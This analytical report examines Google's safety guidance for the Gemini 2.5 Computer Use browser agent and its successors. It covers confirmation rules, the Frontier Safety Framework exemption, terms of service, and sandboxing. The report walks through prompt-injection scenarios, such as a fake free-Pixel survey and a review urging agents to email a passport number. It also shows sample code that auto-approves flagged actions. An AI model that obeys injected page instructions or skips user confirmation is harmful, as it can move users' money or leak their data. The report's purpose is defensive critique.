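# Google's Safety Guidance for the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Tool

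## What did Google release in October 2025, and what risks did it name?

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is an AI model that operates a web browser. Given a task in plain language and a picture of the screen, it returns the next action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Google released it on 7 October 2025 as a public preview for software developers, who use it through the Gemini API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to Gemini models. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), the launch post from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, argues that such a model is needed because many digital tasks still have no structured interface for other programs. An agent that has to fill in a form or work behind a login must therefore use the same buttons and fields as people. Google was already using versions of the model to test user interfaces, in the experimental browser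 agent Project Mariner, and in parts of AI Mode in Search.

The model is a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from June 2025, that Google trained further to control user interfaces. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), Google optimized it mainly for browsers. It also showed promise on phones, but Google had not yet optimized it for controlling a desktop operating system.

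Google's safety guidance for developers is in three documents. The model card is a short public account of the model's uses, limits, tests and safeguards. The Gemini API Additional Terms of Service are the contract. The developer documentation, a web page that Google has edited often, gives the practical advice. The 13 May 2026 version of that page, *Computer Use*, still covered the October model in full, but by 24 September 2026 Google had labeled the instructions for that model "Legacy" in *Computer use*.

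### The agent loop

The Computer Use tool is the part of the Gemini API through which the model proposes screen actions. It works only inside an agent loop, which the developer has to write. In the May 2026 documentation, the loop has four steps.

1. The client code, meaning the developer's own program, sends the model the user's request with the Computer Use tool switched on. It can also exclude certain actions or define extra ones.
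2. The model analyzes the request and a screenshot and returns a proposed action, such as a click at a given point. A safety decision may come with the proposal. This is the verdict of the per-step safety service, a separate check that Google runs outside the model on each action.
3. The client code carries out the action in the browser, or first asks the user if the safety decision requires confirmation.
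4. The client code takes a new screenshot and sends it back with the current web address. The loop then resumes at step 2, until the agent completes the task, an error occurs, or a safety response or the user ends it.

In one of Google's examples, the user wants the three cheapest smart fridges under $4,000, and the model proposes typing a search query at x = 371, y = 470. The coordinates are on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the screen's actual size. On the recommended screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the client code converts them to a point about 534 pixels from the left and 423 from the top, clicks there and types the text. The documentation defines thirteen such actions, including navigating to an address, pressing a key combination and dragging an object.

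The model's proposed actions happen only when the client code carries them out, so Google and the developer share responsibility. Google trains the model and runs the per-step check, which can flag or block a proposal. The developer chooses the machine, the accounts that the browser is logged in to, and what the program does with each proposal. A safety decision is sent to the client code and has an effect only if the code reads it.

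In the main walkthrough of the May 2026 copy, the function in Google's sample code that carries out actions does not check the safety decision. Google provides a second version further down the page, under the heading on safety, that checks the decision and asks the user to confirm. A developer who copied only the walkthrough would have a program that carried out flagged proposals without asking the user, although the terms of service forbid bypassing a required confirmation.

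### Three lists of risks

The documentation, the model card and the launch post each name three risks, and the lists do not match.

The May 2026 documentation begins with untrusted content and scams. In Google's example, a user asks the agent to buy a Pixel, Google's phone, and the model comes across a page that promises a free Pixel for completing a survey. Google warns that there is "some chance" the model will complete the survey. An ordinary scam written for people could work on the agent because it looks so much like what the user asked for.

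The next risk is unintended actions. The model can misread the user's goal or the page, click the wrong button, or fill in the wrong form, which may cause the task to fail or data to leak. The last risk is policy violations. Someone may direct the agent, deliberately or not, to do something Google's policies prohibit, such as compromising a system's security or controlling medical devices.

Google DeepMind's model card first lists deliberate attacks, which it calls "intentional adversarial misuse". The only tactic it cites there is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or other content to redirect the agent. Next, it lists unintentional failures, and its main example is an irreversible action that harms a user. The last item is the release of sensitive or harmful information, which covers personal data as well as hateful, discriminatory or illegal output. The other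 two lists have no heading for this last risk, which is the usual worry about chatbots.

The launch post groups the risks in yet another way: misuse by users, unexpected model behavior, and prompt injections and scams on the web. Google DeepMind refers readers to the card for a description of "these three key risks", but the card describes a different set of three.

| What goes wrong | Documentation (May 2026) | Model card | Launch post |
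|---|---|---|---|
| A web page deceives or redirects the agent | Untrusted content and scams | Intentional adversarial misuse | Prompt injections and scams |
| The model misreads the task or the page | Unintended actions | Unintentional failure modes | Unexpected model behavior |
| A user sets the agent to do harm | Policy violations | Intentional adversarial misuse, without an example | Intentional misuse by users |
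| The model outputs hateful, illegal or private content | No separate heading | Release of sensitive or harmful information | No separate heading |

The model card groups web pages that hijack the agent with users who do harm themselves, calling both "adversarial misuse". This can mislead anyone choosing safeguards, because the two risks need different defenses. Asking the user for confirmation gives the victim of a hijacking a chance to notice it, but it doesn't stop a user who intends harm, because that user will say yes. The launch post is the shortest of the three texts, but it is the better guide on this point because it clearly separates the two risks.

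The 29 October 2026 copy of Google's *Computer use* replaces the list with one sentence about untrusted content and errors in carrying out actions. It no longer includes the Pixel example or the heading on policy violations.

### What Google tested

The model card contains far more about the model's performance than about its safety. For safety, Google DeepMind relied on the evaluations it had already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card also lists further work on the new model: automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming (specialists trying to make the model misbehave), assurance evaluations by people outside the development team, and a review before release. Google DeepMind writes that the card will give results from some of the internal safety evaluations, but the text that follows lists risks and mitigations with no figures.

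The most important figure missing from the October card is the rate at which the model resisted prompt injection. Tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro are a weak substitute. They may show how the underlying model responds to a harmful request in text, but the new model reads instructions from a screenshot and responds with clicks. Google was well aware of prompt injection by May 2025, when Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced a white paper on securing the Gemini 2.5 family, using an agent that summarizes a user's emails as its opening example. An agent that can also send emails could do more harm, and the card has no measurement of how much the added training helped or hurt.

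At its release, the model completed 69.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, according to the official leaderboard. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) explains that, for the leaderboard results, three people judged each attempt independently, the majority decided, and the benchmark's organizers validated the results. Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, measured 65.7% on its own setup, where the nearest competitor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, reached 61.0%.

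The scores on WebVoyager, another web benchmark, deserve more caution. Google reported 88.9% and Browserbase reported 79.9%. Google DeepMind moved outdated dates into the future and dropped tasks that were no longer possible, leaving 559 of the original 643. It acknowledged that self-reported results on this benchmark are hard to compare because each developer drops different tasks. Browserbase ran all the models on the same tasks on the same day.

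At launch, the model beat its rivals on these web benchmarks but failed about three in ten tasks on Online-Mind2Web. This failure rate does not measure harm, because the benchmark counts a wrong price in a final answer the same as an order sent to the wrong address, and it does not show how often either happens. Still, the rate gives developers reason to plan for unintended actions, and it partly explains why the documentation advised close supervision for important tasks.

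### The exemption from the Frontier Safety Framework

Google has a separate procedure for the most severe risks, set out in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Version 3.0 appeared on 22 September 2025, two weeks before the launch. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards might contribute to severe harm. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The framework's approach to models that might undermine human control is more tentative.

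Google did not put the Computer Use model through this procedure. According to the model card, use of the model is restricted to the Computer Use tool, which limits its capabilities to controlling browser and mobile interfaces, so it is "not in scope".

This is a poor reason, because an agent that can click and type in a browser can in principle reach whatever a person can reach there, including email, bank accounts, cloud servers and programming environments. According to the May 2026 documentation, developers can also add their own functions, so the model isn't limited to clicking. Google demonstrates this by turning the browser agent into one that operates an Android phone. The same page gives the model an output limit of 64,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also lists compromising security among the things someone could use the tool to do, and cyberattacks are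 one of the subjects the Framework covers.

The exemption also fits badly with the Framework's text. Google DeepMind expects any risk assessment to examine agency and tool use, and it promises to reassess a later version of a model that has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better. The sections on scope and risk assessment contain no exception for models that Google offers through a single tool. Google trained a general model to operate a browser and advertised it as better at this than its competitors, which looks like the kind of change that should make Google consider whether a reassessment is needed.

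Google's conclusion may well have been right, but the reason it gave does not support it. A better argument was that Google had already assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Framework allows an earlier assessment to stand where it is still appropriate. Practice at filling in web forms is unlikely to teach a model anything about pathogens. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published a month after the launch, records that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber capability, which flags that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. It had not reached the critical level itself. Because the base model had already reached the alert threshold, added skill at acting on a computer was worth at least a short test. The test would probably have found nothing alarming, since the stronger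 Gemini 3 Pro also stayed below the critical level.

### Later models with the tool built in

Google soon began building computer use into its general models instead of keeping it in a separate one. Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, included the tool. In June 2026, Google extended it to browsers, phones and desktops in its main Flash model, as Quiros (2026) describes in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The old exemption could not apply to these models, because a general model is not restricted to one tool. They do fall under the Framework, but their cards include much less about the particular risks of operating a screen.

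Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) has no results on computer-use safety or prompt injection, and for severe risks it relies on the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a computer-use performance score of 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Its automated safety tests cover the content and tone of the model's answers and its needless refusals. The card is dated 19 May 2026, five weeks before Google added the tool to the model, and Google DeepMind's index of these documents, *Model cards*, still showed that date on 23 November. Quiros wrote that Google had used targeted adversarial training (training on simulated attacks) against prompt injection in 3.5 Flash. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that no published research or red-team results backed the claim.

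The pattern continued through the summer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) contains a full table of results under the Framework, which shows that the model again reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Its only information on computer use is another score, 47.9% on the newer OSWorld-2.0. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) covers the model that Google's documentation recommended for computer use in October 2026. It lists computer use among the areas tested for performance, repeats the same kinds of content-safety test, and relies on the frontier assessment of 3.7 Flash.

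Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers Google's most capable model with the tool at greater length, with chapters on safeguards while the model runs, monitoring after launch and the Framework's risk domains. None of the four cards gives a figure for how often a hostile web page succeeds in redirecting an agent that runs on the Flash models, which cost less and which Google recommends for this work.

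## When must the agent stop and ask a person?

Google requires a person to approve any high-stakes action before the agent takes it. Such an action has serious consequences or is hard to undo, such as making a payment, sending a message or changing sensitive records. The October 2025 tool applies this rule through the model's training, a safety service that checks each step, and the system instruction, which is text that tells the model how to behave throughout a task. The training and safety service are there by default, but the developer has to add the system instruction.

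### The three layers

Google DeepMind trained the model to recognize when a task involves a high-stakes action, such as making a purchase, downloading a file or sending a message for the user. It also trained the model to follow a system instruction to ask first. The model card does not guarantee that the model will ask without that instruction.

According to the card, the safety service prevents actions that Google's policies prohibit and blocks sites known for illegal or dangerous content. It requires confirmation for payments, messages, changes to files, and access to health or financial records.

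In the May 2026 documentation, Google presents the system instruction as an optional addition to these "built-in" checks. A developer can use it to make the model request confirmation for more kinds of action, or to rule some out. It protects less against a hostile web page than the safety service does, because the same model reads both the instruction and the page, and a page that deceives the model may also cause it to violate the instruction.

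The safety service and the system instruction also interrupt the agent in different ways. The service attaches its decision to a proposed click. Under Google's sample system instruction, the model stops proposing actions and writes the user a question. The loop in Google's walkthrough treats any response without a proposed action as the end of the task, so it prints the text after the words "Agent finished" and closes the browser. If a developer adds the sample instruction to the walkthrough, the program will show the question and quit before the user can answer. The code needs an extra branch that waits for a reply and sends it to the model with a new screenshot.

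### A money transfer, step by step

Suppose a user has logged in to a bank and asks the agent to send $200 to Ana Ruiz. The model proposes opening the transfer page, then typing the name and the amount. The client code carries out each step and returns a screenshot. If the safety service doesn't flag a step, the model's response contains no safety decision, which the May documentation treats as permission. But the service could require confirmation at one of these steps, because the model card lists access to financial records among the actions that need it.

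Once the form is complete, the model proposes clicking "Send". The response might then include the following, which uses Google's fields with invented values.

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "id": "call_17",
  "name": "click_at",
  "arguments": {
    "x": 512,
    "y": 780,
    "safety_decision": {
      "decision": "require_confirmation",
      "explanation": "This click sends $200 to Ana Ruiz."
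    }
  }
}
```

The money is still in the account. The client code now has to show the request to the user and wait. Google's May sample prints a warning in red, followed by the explanation. It then asks "Do you wish to proceed?" and repeats the question until someone types yes or no. After a yes, the code clicks the button, takes a screenshot and returns the result with a safety acknowledgement, the field in which it reports that the user agreed:

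```json
{
  "type": "function_result",
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "name": "click_at",
  "result": [
    { "type": "text",
      "text": "{\"url\": \"...\", \"safety_acknowledgement\": true}" },
    { "type": "image", "mime_type": "image/png", "data": "..." }
  ]
}
```

The acknowledgement reaches Google after the click, when the bank already has the order. The API can stop the agent from continuing by rejecting a result that lacks the acknowledgement field, but it can't prevent the payment.

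The API also cannot detect whether a person answered. The client code sets the acknowledgement field, and it can set it to true without asking anyone. One of Google's May snippets hardcodes that value. *Drive a browser with Gemini Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, a company that provides browsers for agents, includes sample code that acknowledges safety decisions automatically. The guide advises developers to replace this with human approval. Google's terms of service back up the field with a ban on bypassing confirmation.

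If the user answers no, the May sample skips the click. Google writes that the loop then ends, but the sample's `break` statement exits only the inner loop, which runs the actions in a single response. The developer has to end the outer loop as well. The sample runs each response's actions in order, so any that come before the flagged one have already happened when the user refuses.

The model card allows the confirmation to come "from a developer or user", while the May documentation requires it from the end user. Developers should follow the documentation here, because someone who builds a shopping agent, for example, cannot know whether a customer wants a particular purchase.

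### Google's sample system instruction

The sample in the May 2026 documentation has two rules. Rule 1 lists nine categories in which the agent must stop and seek the user's permission:

- consent and agreements, including terms of service, privacy policies and cookie banners
- robot detection, meaning CAPTCHAs and other tests that tell people from programs
- financial transactions, including purchases, transfers and gambling
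- sending emails and messages, and posting on social media or forums
- viewing or changing health, financial or government records, and revealing or changing identifiers such as a bank account number
- opening, downloading or saving files from the web, and sharing or transferring data
- using the browser's history, bookmarks, autofill data or saved passwords
- logging in to any account, and impersonation
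- obstacles that the agent can't get past, where the user should take over

For most of these, the agent should do all the preparation and stop just before the irreversible step. To send money, the agent enters the recipient and the amount, then asks before clicking "Send". To post a message, it writes the full message, then asks before clicking "Post". After the user agrees, the agent must get a fresh view of the screen before it continues.

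Stopping this late lets the user check the actual name, sum or wording. But filling in a form can do harm before anyone submits it, because a website can record what a visitor types. On a fraudulent payment page, asking the user just before "Confirm Purchase" is too late to protect the card number. The instruction lists revealing a card number as a reason to stop, but it doesn't explain how this fits with entering "all necessary information" first. A developer could fix this by requiring a separate stop before the agent types any sensitive data.

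Google's list also requires the agent to get permission before logging in to the bank and before looking at financial records. Read strictly, the instruction would have the agent ask up to three times for one transfer, but Google's example shows only the last request.

Rule 2 covers any action outside the nine categories. The agent's default for these is to "Actuate", which means it must take every step needed to move the task forward. The safety of this default depends on how complete the list is, and the list has gaps. It covers downloading, saving and sharing files but not deleting them, and it leaves out canceling a booking and changing a password. The word "irreversible" appears in the explanation of when to ask, but the rules don't require the agent to ask just because an action is irreversible.

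In other places the list is too broad. An agent that gathers product information, for example, would have to stop at every file it opened from the web. Developers should therefore adapt the sample's categories to the agent's job. An agent with access to valuable accounts also needs a general category for actions that the user cannot undo.

### Forbidden actions that need confirmation

The wording is least clear on legal terms and CAPTCHAs. In the sample, the agent is "FORBIDDEN" from accepting terms of service for the user and must "NEVER" attempt a CAPTCHA, even if it can solve one. Yet in both cases it must also ask the user to confirm "before performing these actions", which contradicts the ban by implying that the agent may act once the user agrees. Google may have meant that the user should perform these actions, but then the agent should hand over control rather than ask for confirmation.

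Google's example of a safety decision conflicts with its sample code. The model encounters a checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot" and proposes clicking it. The safety decision requires confirmation, and its explanation includes a request for the user to complete the challenge and any further steps, so the user is meant to click the box. But if the user answers yes, Google's sample code carries out the model's proposed click. If a user ticks the box and then types "yes" to report it, the agent will click the same spot again.

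Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, the guide for its cloud customers, lists bypassing "security measures like CAPTCHAs" as a policy violation in a copy of 23 June 2026, so letting the agent click on a CAPTCHA is risky. The guide also contains the same ambiguous example. The safer reading is that the person completes the test while the agent waits.

Google's 29 October 2026 documentation shows developers how to define a better tool for this, a function called `yield_to_user`, which the model calls to return control to the person and give a reason. Google's example is a login that needs a second authentication code. The function would work equally well for CAPTCHAs and contracts, but the sample system instruction on the same page doesn't use it and still has the contradictory wording.

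### The policy categories of June 2026

Google made the safety service configurable when it added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API docs updates* (2026), an outside log of changes to Google's documentation, dates the new safety policies to 24 June 2026. The seven policies differ from the categories in the sample system instruction.

| Built-in policy | What it covers (October 2026) | How the sample system instruction differs |
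|---|---|---|
| `FINANCIAL_TRANSACTIONS` | Payments, retail checkout, regulated goods | Also names gambling |
| `SENSITIVE_DATA_MODIFICATION` | Changes to health, financial or government records | Also covers viewing them |
| `COMMUNICATION_TOOL` | Emails, chat messages, drafts | Also names social media posts; lets the agent write the message before asking |
| `ACCOUNT_CREATION` | New accounts on websites | Covers logging in; mentions new accounts only as a form of impersonation |
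| `DATA_MODIFICATION` | Changes to files, data sharing, deletion | Covers downloads, but not deletion |
| `USER_CONSENT_MANAGEMENT` | Cookie banners and privacy prompts | No major difference |
| `LEGAL_TERMS_AND_AGREEMENTS` | Terms of service and binding contracts | No major difference |

None of the seven descriptions mentions CAPTCHAs, logins or saved passwords, so a developer who wants the agent to stop at these should say so in the system instruction. The 2025 model card described a service that required confirmation before the agent accessed sensitive records. The new policy on these records looks narrower because it mentions only changes to them. An agent that copies the contents of a medical file may do serious harm without changing anything.

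The descriptions also don't match the verdicts that client code receives. Google writes that one policy "requires user takeover", another "prevents" the action, and a third "blocks or triggers confirmation". The possible verdicts are allowed, confirmation required and blocked, and none means that the user should take over. Developers can't tell from the table whether an action involving a contract will require confirmation or be blocked, so their code has to handle both.

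In the documentation, the user confirmation policies are built in and developers choose which to disable, so they should expect confirmation requests without having asked for them. It is therefore misleading to call confirmation one of two "optional" safeguards for businesses, as Quiros did when Google announced the redesign. The other safeguard, a check of screenshots for prompt injection, is off unless the developer turns it on.

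A developer disables a policy by naming it in the `disabled_safety_policies` field. In Google's example, an agent tidies a folder by archiving old logs, and the developer disables `DATA_MODIFICATION` so that the agent can work without interruption. This removes more safeguards than the task requires, because the same policy also covers deleting and sharing data. Archiving logs doesn't require sending them to anyone, so a developer who follows the example should limit the agent's network access by other means.

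Disabling a policy does not rule out requests for confirmation. On 25 June, a day after the redesign, Google renamed the field from `safety_policy_overrides` to its present name and added a note on this point. In the copy of 7 September, Google writes that overrides "indicate your preference", but that the model may still require confirmation "in some cases", which it does not list. An agent that runs overnight with a policy disabled may therefore stop and wait for an answer. Google tells developers to handle safety decisions whatever they have disabled.

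The October copy describes the policies more cautiously than the September copy, saying that they "help to determine" whether the user has to confirm, rather than "automatically determine" it.

### Changes between May and October 2026

In the May documentation, Google writes that the developer "must ask the end user to confirm" a flagged action, and that the terms of service do not allow bypassing the request. The October copy has only a short instruction to prompt the user and, if the user agrees, set the acknowledgement. It omits the sentence about bypassing, which was already missing from the 7 September copy.

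The sentence forbidding developers to bypass confirmation disappeared from the Interactions API version of the page, but this does not show that Google dropped the rule. The ban is in the terms of service, which apply whether or not the page repeats them. The May, September and October copies of the page all cover the Interactions API, the newer of two ways to send requests to Gemini. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/computer-use.txt* (2026), a copy from 26 June, shows that developers can switch to a separate version for the older method, `generateContent`. The available copies don't show whether that version still had the sentence in October. Google Cloud's guide also uses `generateContent`, and its copy of 23 June still forbids bypassing confirmation, but that copy dates from the day before the redesign and covers a different product.

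The change to the sample code is more serious. In May, the function that handles confirmation waited for the user to type an answer. Google's October version has the same name and a comment about prompting the user, but it only prints a message and returns "CONTINUE". A second comment, "Or TERMINATE", suggests that the developer should add that option. The code that follows then sets the safety acknowledgement to true. If a developer copies it unchanged, the program approves every flagged action and reports to Google that the user confirmed it. For the transfer above, it would print a message about the $200 and send the money without waiting for an answer.

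The shorter October sample also fails to distinguish between safety decisions, because it checks only whether one is present. Since June, the documentation has listed "blocked" as a possible decision and told developers to halt or handle the interruption. If a blocked action arrives with its decision in the field the sample checks, the code will treat it as a request for confirmation and continue. The May sample didn't read the decision either, but it did ask a person to confirm.

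Google has meanwhile gone from saying in May that developers "may optionally add" a system instruction to advising them in October to implement one. The sample instruction is complete for Python and JavaScript, but the October versions for Java and Go are cut short. They tell the agent to stop if an action falls into "any of the following categories", but don't list the categories. The next rule is to act by default, so an agent that followed either version literally would have no reason to stop for anything.

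## What may developers build, and who answers for what the agent does?

Google allows a wide range of agents, but its contract makes developers responsible for everything their agents do. Google prohibits some uses and discourages others. It requires confirmation, but nearly all the other technical precautions are recommendations.

### Suggested and prohibited uses

In the May 2026 documentation, Google suggests agents that fill in forms, test web applications, or do research across websites, for example by collecting prices and reviews before a purchase. The October copy has the same list. A testing agent is the safest of these, because it can work on a copy of the site with invented customers. A research agent reads pages written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, but it often doesn't need to log in. A form-filling agent may need real personal data and permission to submit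 it.

The documentation's examples of prohibited uses include compromising a system's security and controlling medical devices. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March 2026, go further on medicine by ruling out clinical practice, medical advice and anything that needs approval from a medical device regulator. The ban on clinical practice probably covers an agent that copies test results into a hospital's patient records, even though the agent doesn't control a medical device.

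The terms also exclude applications aimed at under-18s and require developers to follow Google's Prohibited Use Policy. That policy bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment and finance unless a human supervises, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. An agent could therefore collect job applications from a recruitment site, but not reject candidates on its own.

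A user's consent does not lift these bans, although the launch post is unclear about this. Google DeepMind lists compromising security and controlling medical devices among the actions that developers can stop the model from "auto-completing". One control it offers is a system instruction that makes the agent either refuse or ask the user, but the agent must refuse if the action is prohibited.

Under the terms, Google may use content that developers submit under the free quota to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. Google therefore tells developers not to submit sensitive or personal information. The agent's screenshots show everything on the screen, so a developer on the free quota should test with an invented account rather than a real inbox. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the stricter data rules for paying customers also apply to free use.

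### The preview warning

In its May documentation, Google warned that the tool, as a preview, "may be prone to errors and security vulnerabilities". It recommended close supervision for important tasks. It also advised against, but did not prohibit, using the tool for "critical decisions, sensitive data, or actions where serious errors cannot be corrected".

Read literally, the warning excludes some of what Google advertised. Google DeepMind wrote in the model card that the model is well suited to "transactions on behalf of the user", such as organizing files and making appointments. Most appointments are easy to cancel, but an agent organizing files can permanently overwrite one. In a launch demonstration, the agent copied details from a pet-care sign-up site into a spa's customer database and booked a visit. Many businesses would consider their customer records sensitive. Google's sample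 system instruction, on the same page as the warning, includes directions for sending money.

The texts are compatible if the warning describes tasks to avoid and confirmation limits the damage when developers go ahead anyway, but Google doesn't explain this. Developers would do better to ask how much harm a wrong click would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Booking a refundable hotel room passes that test, but filing a tax return fails it even with confirmation, because the user may approve the form without noticing a mistake in it.

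The warning no longer appears in the copy of 29 October 2026. Google had shut down the 2.5 model by then, and Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* gives the date as 28 July. The newer models may make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are no easier to undo, so the advice on uncorrectable errors still applies.

### Production use on Google Cloud

Google offered the model through Google AI Studio, its site for developers, and Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for businesses. In its launch post, Google urged all developers to test their systems thoroughly before launch, but did not mention that customers on Vertex AI needed written permission to launch anything.

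Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (last modified 18 September 2025) prohibited customers from using the products for "commercial or production purposes" unless Google allowed it in writing, for example in the documentation or an order form. The terms also prohibited customers from disclosing the model's output to a third party. An agent that types generated text into another company's website arguably discloses output in this way, so the terms may have restricted even trials on live sites.

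Google Cloud tightened the rule before relaxing it. Under the version of 18 November 2025, customers could use preview products only for evaluation and testing. The version of 22 April 2026 exempted twelve named models, including Gemini 3 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. At that point, customers needed either written permission or a newer model to put an agent into production. Google Cloud's terms as of 20 November 2026 keep the limit as the default but exempt many more products, including paid previews.

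The March 2026 terms for the Gemini API contain no such ban. They limit the API to professional or business purposes, and their clause on agents refers to use "in production environments". In spring 2026, a developer using the Gemini API could therefore sell a product built on the 2.5 model, while a Google Cloud customer needed special permission to do so.

### The "Agentic Services" clause

The clause on agents in the March 2026 terms makes developers "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed by the service". Their responsibilities include deciding whether the service suits the purpose, authorizing its access to data and systems, and supervising it in production. They also may not "automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation".

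The examples are reasonable because the developer controls those things. But "solely" also covers a harmful action that Google's own safety service should have flagged and didn't. The developer can't inspect that service and can only estimate how often it fails by testing it from outside.

The clause divides responsibility between Google and the developer, but a customer may not have agreed to it. If the agent sends that customer's money to the wrong account, whether the customer can recover it from either company depends on the law and any other contracts.

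The same terms are stricter about robots than about agents. Google warns that its robotics models may act unpredictably, and developers must agree not to use them for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare and transportation. The clause on agents contains neither the warning nor the restriction.

Google most likely added its ban on bypassing a required confirmation in the terms dated 7 October 2025, the day the tool became public, although the 25 September version is also possible. The ban is absent from the version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) that took effect on 20 May. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* (2025) lists later versions dated 25 September, 7 October and 17 October. The model card, dated 7 October, already mentions that the applicable terms include the ban, so the ban was in place by launch day.

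Google revised the terms ten days after the launch and again by March 2026, so the wording may have changed. Only the ban on bypassing appears in the card, so the card doesn't show whether developers were "solely responsible" from the start.

The May 2026 documentation says developers are "not allowed to bypass requests for human confirmation". It cites the terms for this rule, but the terms prohibit only bypassing the requests "automatically". Code that reports a confirmation without asking anyone breaks both versions. If an employee of the developer reads each request and approves it for the customer, the bypass isn't automatic, because a person made each decision, but the documentation requires the end user to decide.

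A button that lets the user approve everything in advance is a harder case, because the user has chosen to allow the actions but the program approves each request automatically. The clause covers "any requests", so the safer reading is that it prohibits such a button. Switching off one of Google's safety policies is different because it reduces the number of requests instead of answering them automatically.

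In a dispute, a developer could argue that the contract's narrower wording prevails, since the documentation cites the contract as its authority. The terms explicitly require developers to follow the documentation for one service, Grounding with Google Maps, but the clause on agents has no such requirement. Developers should follow the documentation's broader rule anyway, because the end user bears the loss.

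Google uses similar language for a finished product. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, the customer is "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for everything they do. This customer is a business that uses the agents, and it may know much less about their weaknesses than a developer would. The paragraph that assigns this responsibility doesn't prohibit bypassing confirmation.

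### The other recommended measures

Google's list of best practices starts with confirmation and has six other measures. In May 2026 Google wrote that developers "can" implement the list, while in the October copy it tells them to. Google Cloud wrote in June that its customers "should" implement its own list, which has only four of the six. The Gemini API terms don't specifically require any of these measures.

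| Measure | Risk it reduces | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to the developer's machine and files | Harm through accounts the agent can use | Setup step in the documentation |
| Input sanitization | Malicious instructions in the text of a prompt | Instructions on web pages | Advised |
| Content guardrails | Harmful content and some prompt injection | Scams that look like ordinary offers | Advised; not on Google Cloud's list |
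| Allowlists and blocklists | Visits to hostile sites | Hostile content on permitted sites | Advised |
| Logging | Failures that nobody notices or can explain | Harm while the agent is running | Advised |
| Consistent environment | Errors caused by pop-ups or changed layouts | Changes to live websites | Advised; not on Google Cloud's list |

**Sandbox.** A sandbox is the closest of the six to a requirement, because Google lists it among the things developers "will need to set up" first. It can be a virtual machine, a container or a dedicated browser profile with limited permissions. These options are not equally strong. A separate profile keeps the agent away from the user's saved passwords, but the browser still runs on the same computer. The sample code in the May documentation opens an ordinary browser window and only advises a sandbox for production in a comment.

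If the agent is logged in to a bank, a transfer it makes from inside a sandboxed virtual machine moves real money, and the sandbox can't undo it. So the developer also has to limit what the agent's accounts can do, for example by giving it a card with a low spending limit. Developers who don't want to build their own sandbox can now get one from Google. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce the general availability of Computer Use sandboxes on 9 September.

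Google advises developers to sanitize "all user-generated text in prompts" against prompt injection. Sanitizing prompts doesn't protect against instructions on web pages. Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight, and the client code cleans that request before sending it. The agent then opens a travel site where someone has posted a review telling visitors to email their passport number to get the lowest fare. The review reaches the model in a screenshot, which the sanitizer never processes.

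Google's May sample sends the user's text only in the first request, so later requests contain no new user text to sanitize. Sanitization is more useful when a program pastes other people's text into the prompt, such as a customer's support ticket. Google warns that sanitization can't replace a secure environment, but doesn't mention that it leaves out web pages.

**Content guardrails** are separate filters that check the agent's inputs and outputs. Google recommends applying them to tool outputs, which include screenshots, so they can cover web pages. They also look for jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its rules. In May, the advice linked to ShieldGemma, Google's family of models for classifying harmful content. A filter for harmful content may well pass a polite request for a passport number, so developers also need one built to detect prompt injection.

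**Allowlists and blocklists.** A blocklist names the sites an agent may not visit, and an allowlist names the only ones it may. Google correctly calls the allowlist more secure, since a blocklist can't include a scam site that appeared this morning. But approved sites can still show the agent text written by strangers, such as shop reviews or emails. An allowlist is also more practical for an agent that files expenses in one company system than for one that compares prices across the web, which may need hundreds of sites.

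Developers should enforce the list in the browser or the network. If the client code checks only the model's `navigate` action, the agent can still reach a forbidden site by clicking a link.

**Logging.** Google advises recording prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety responses and the actions the client code executed. After a bad payment, a developer can use these logs to find out whether the model, the safety service or the client code failed, which matters because the developer bears sole responsibility under the contract. Google's list leaves out the user's answer to each confirmation request. Developers should record that too, since the API can't verify that anyone was asked.

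Logs also create a privacy risk. Screenshots from a banking agent contain balances and account numbers, and the documentation includes no advice on hiding these details or deleting old logs.

Google recommends starting each task from a known, clean state, because unexpected pop-ups and layout changes can confuse the model. This is easy when the agent is testing the developer's own application, but harder on other companies' websites, where the developer can control the browser but not the page.

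### The screenshot check for prompt injection

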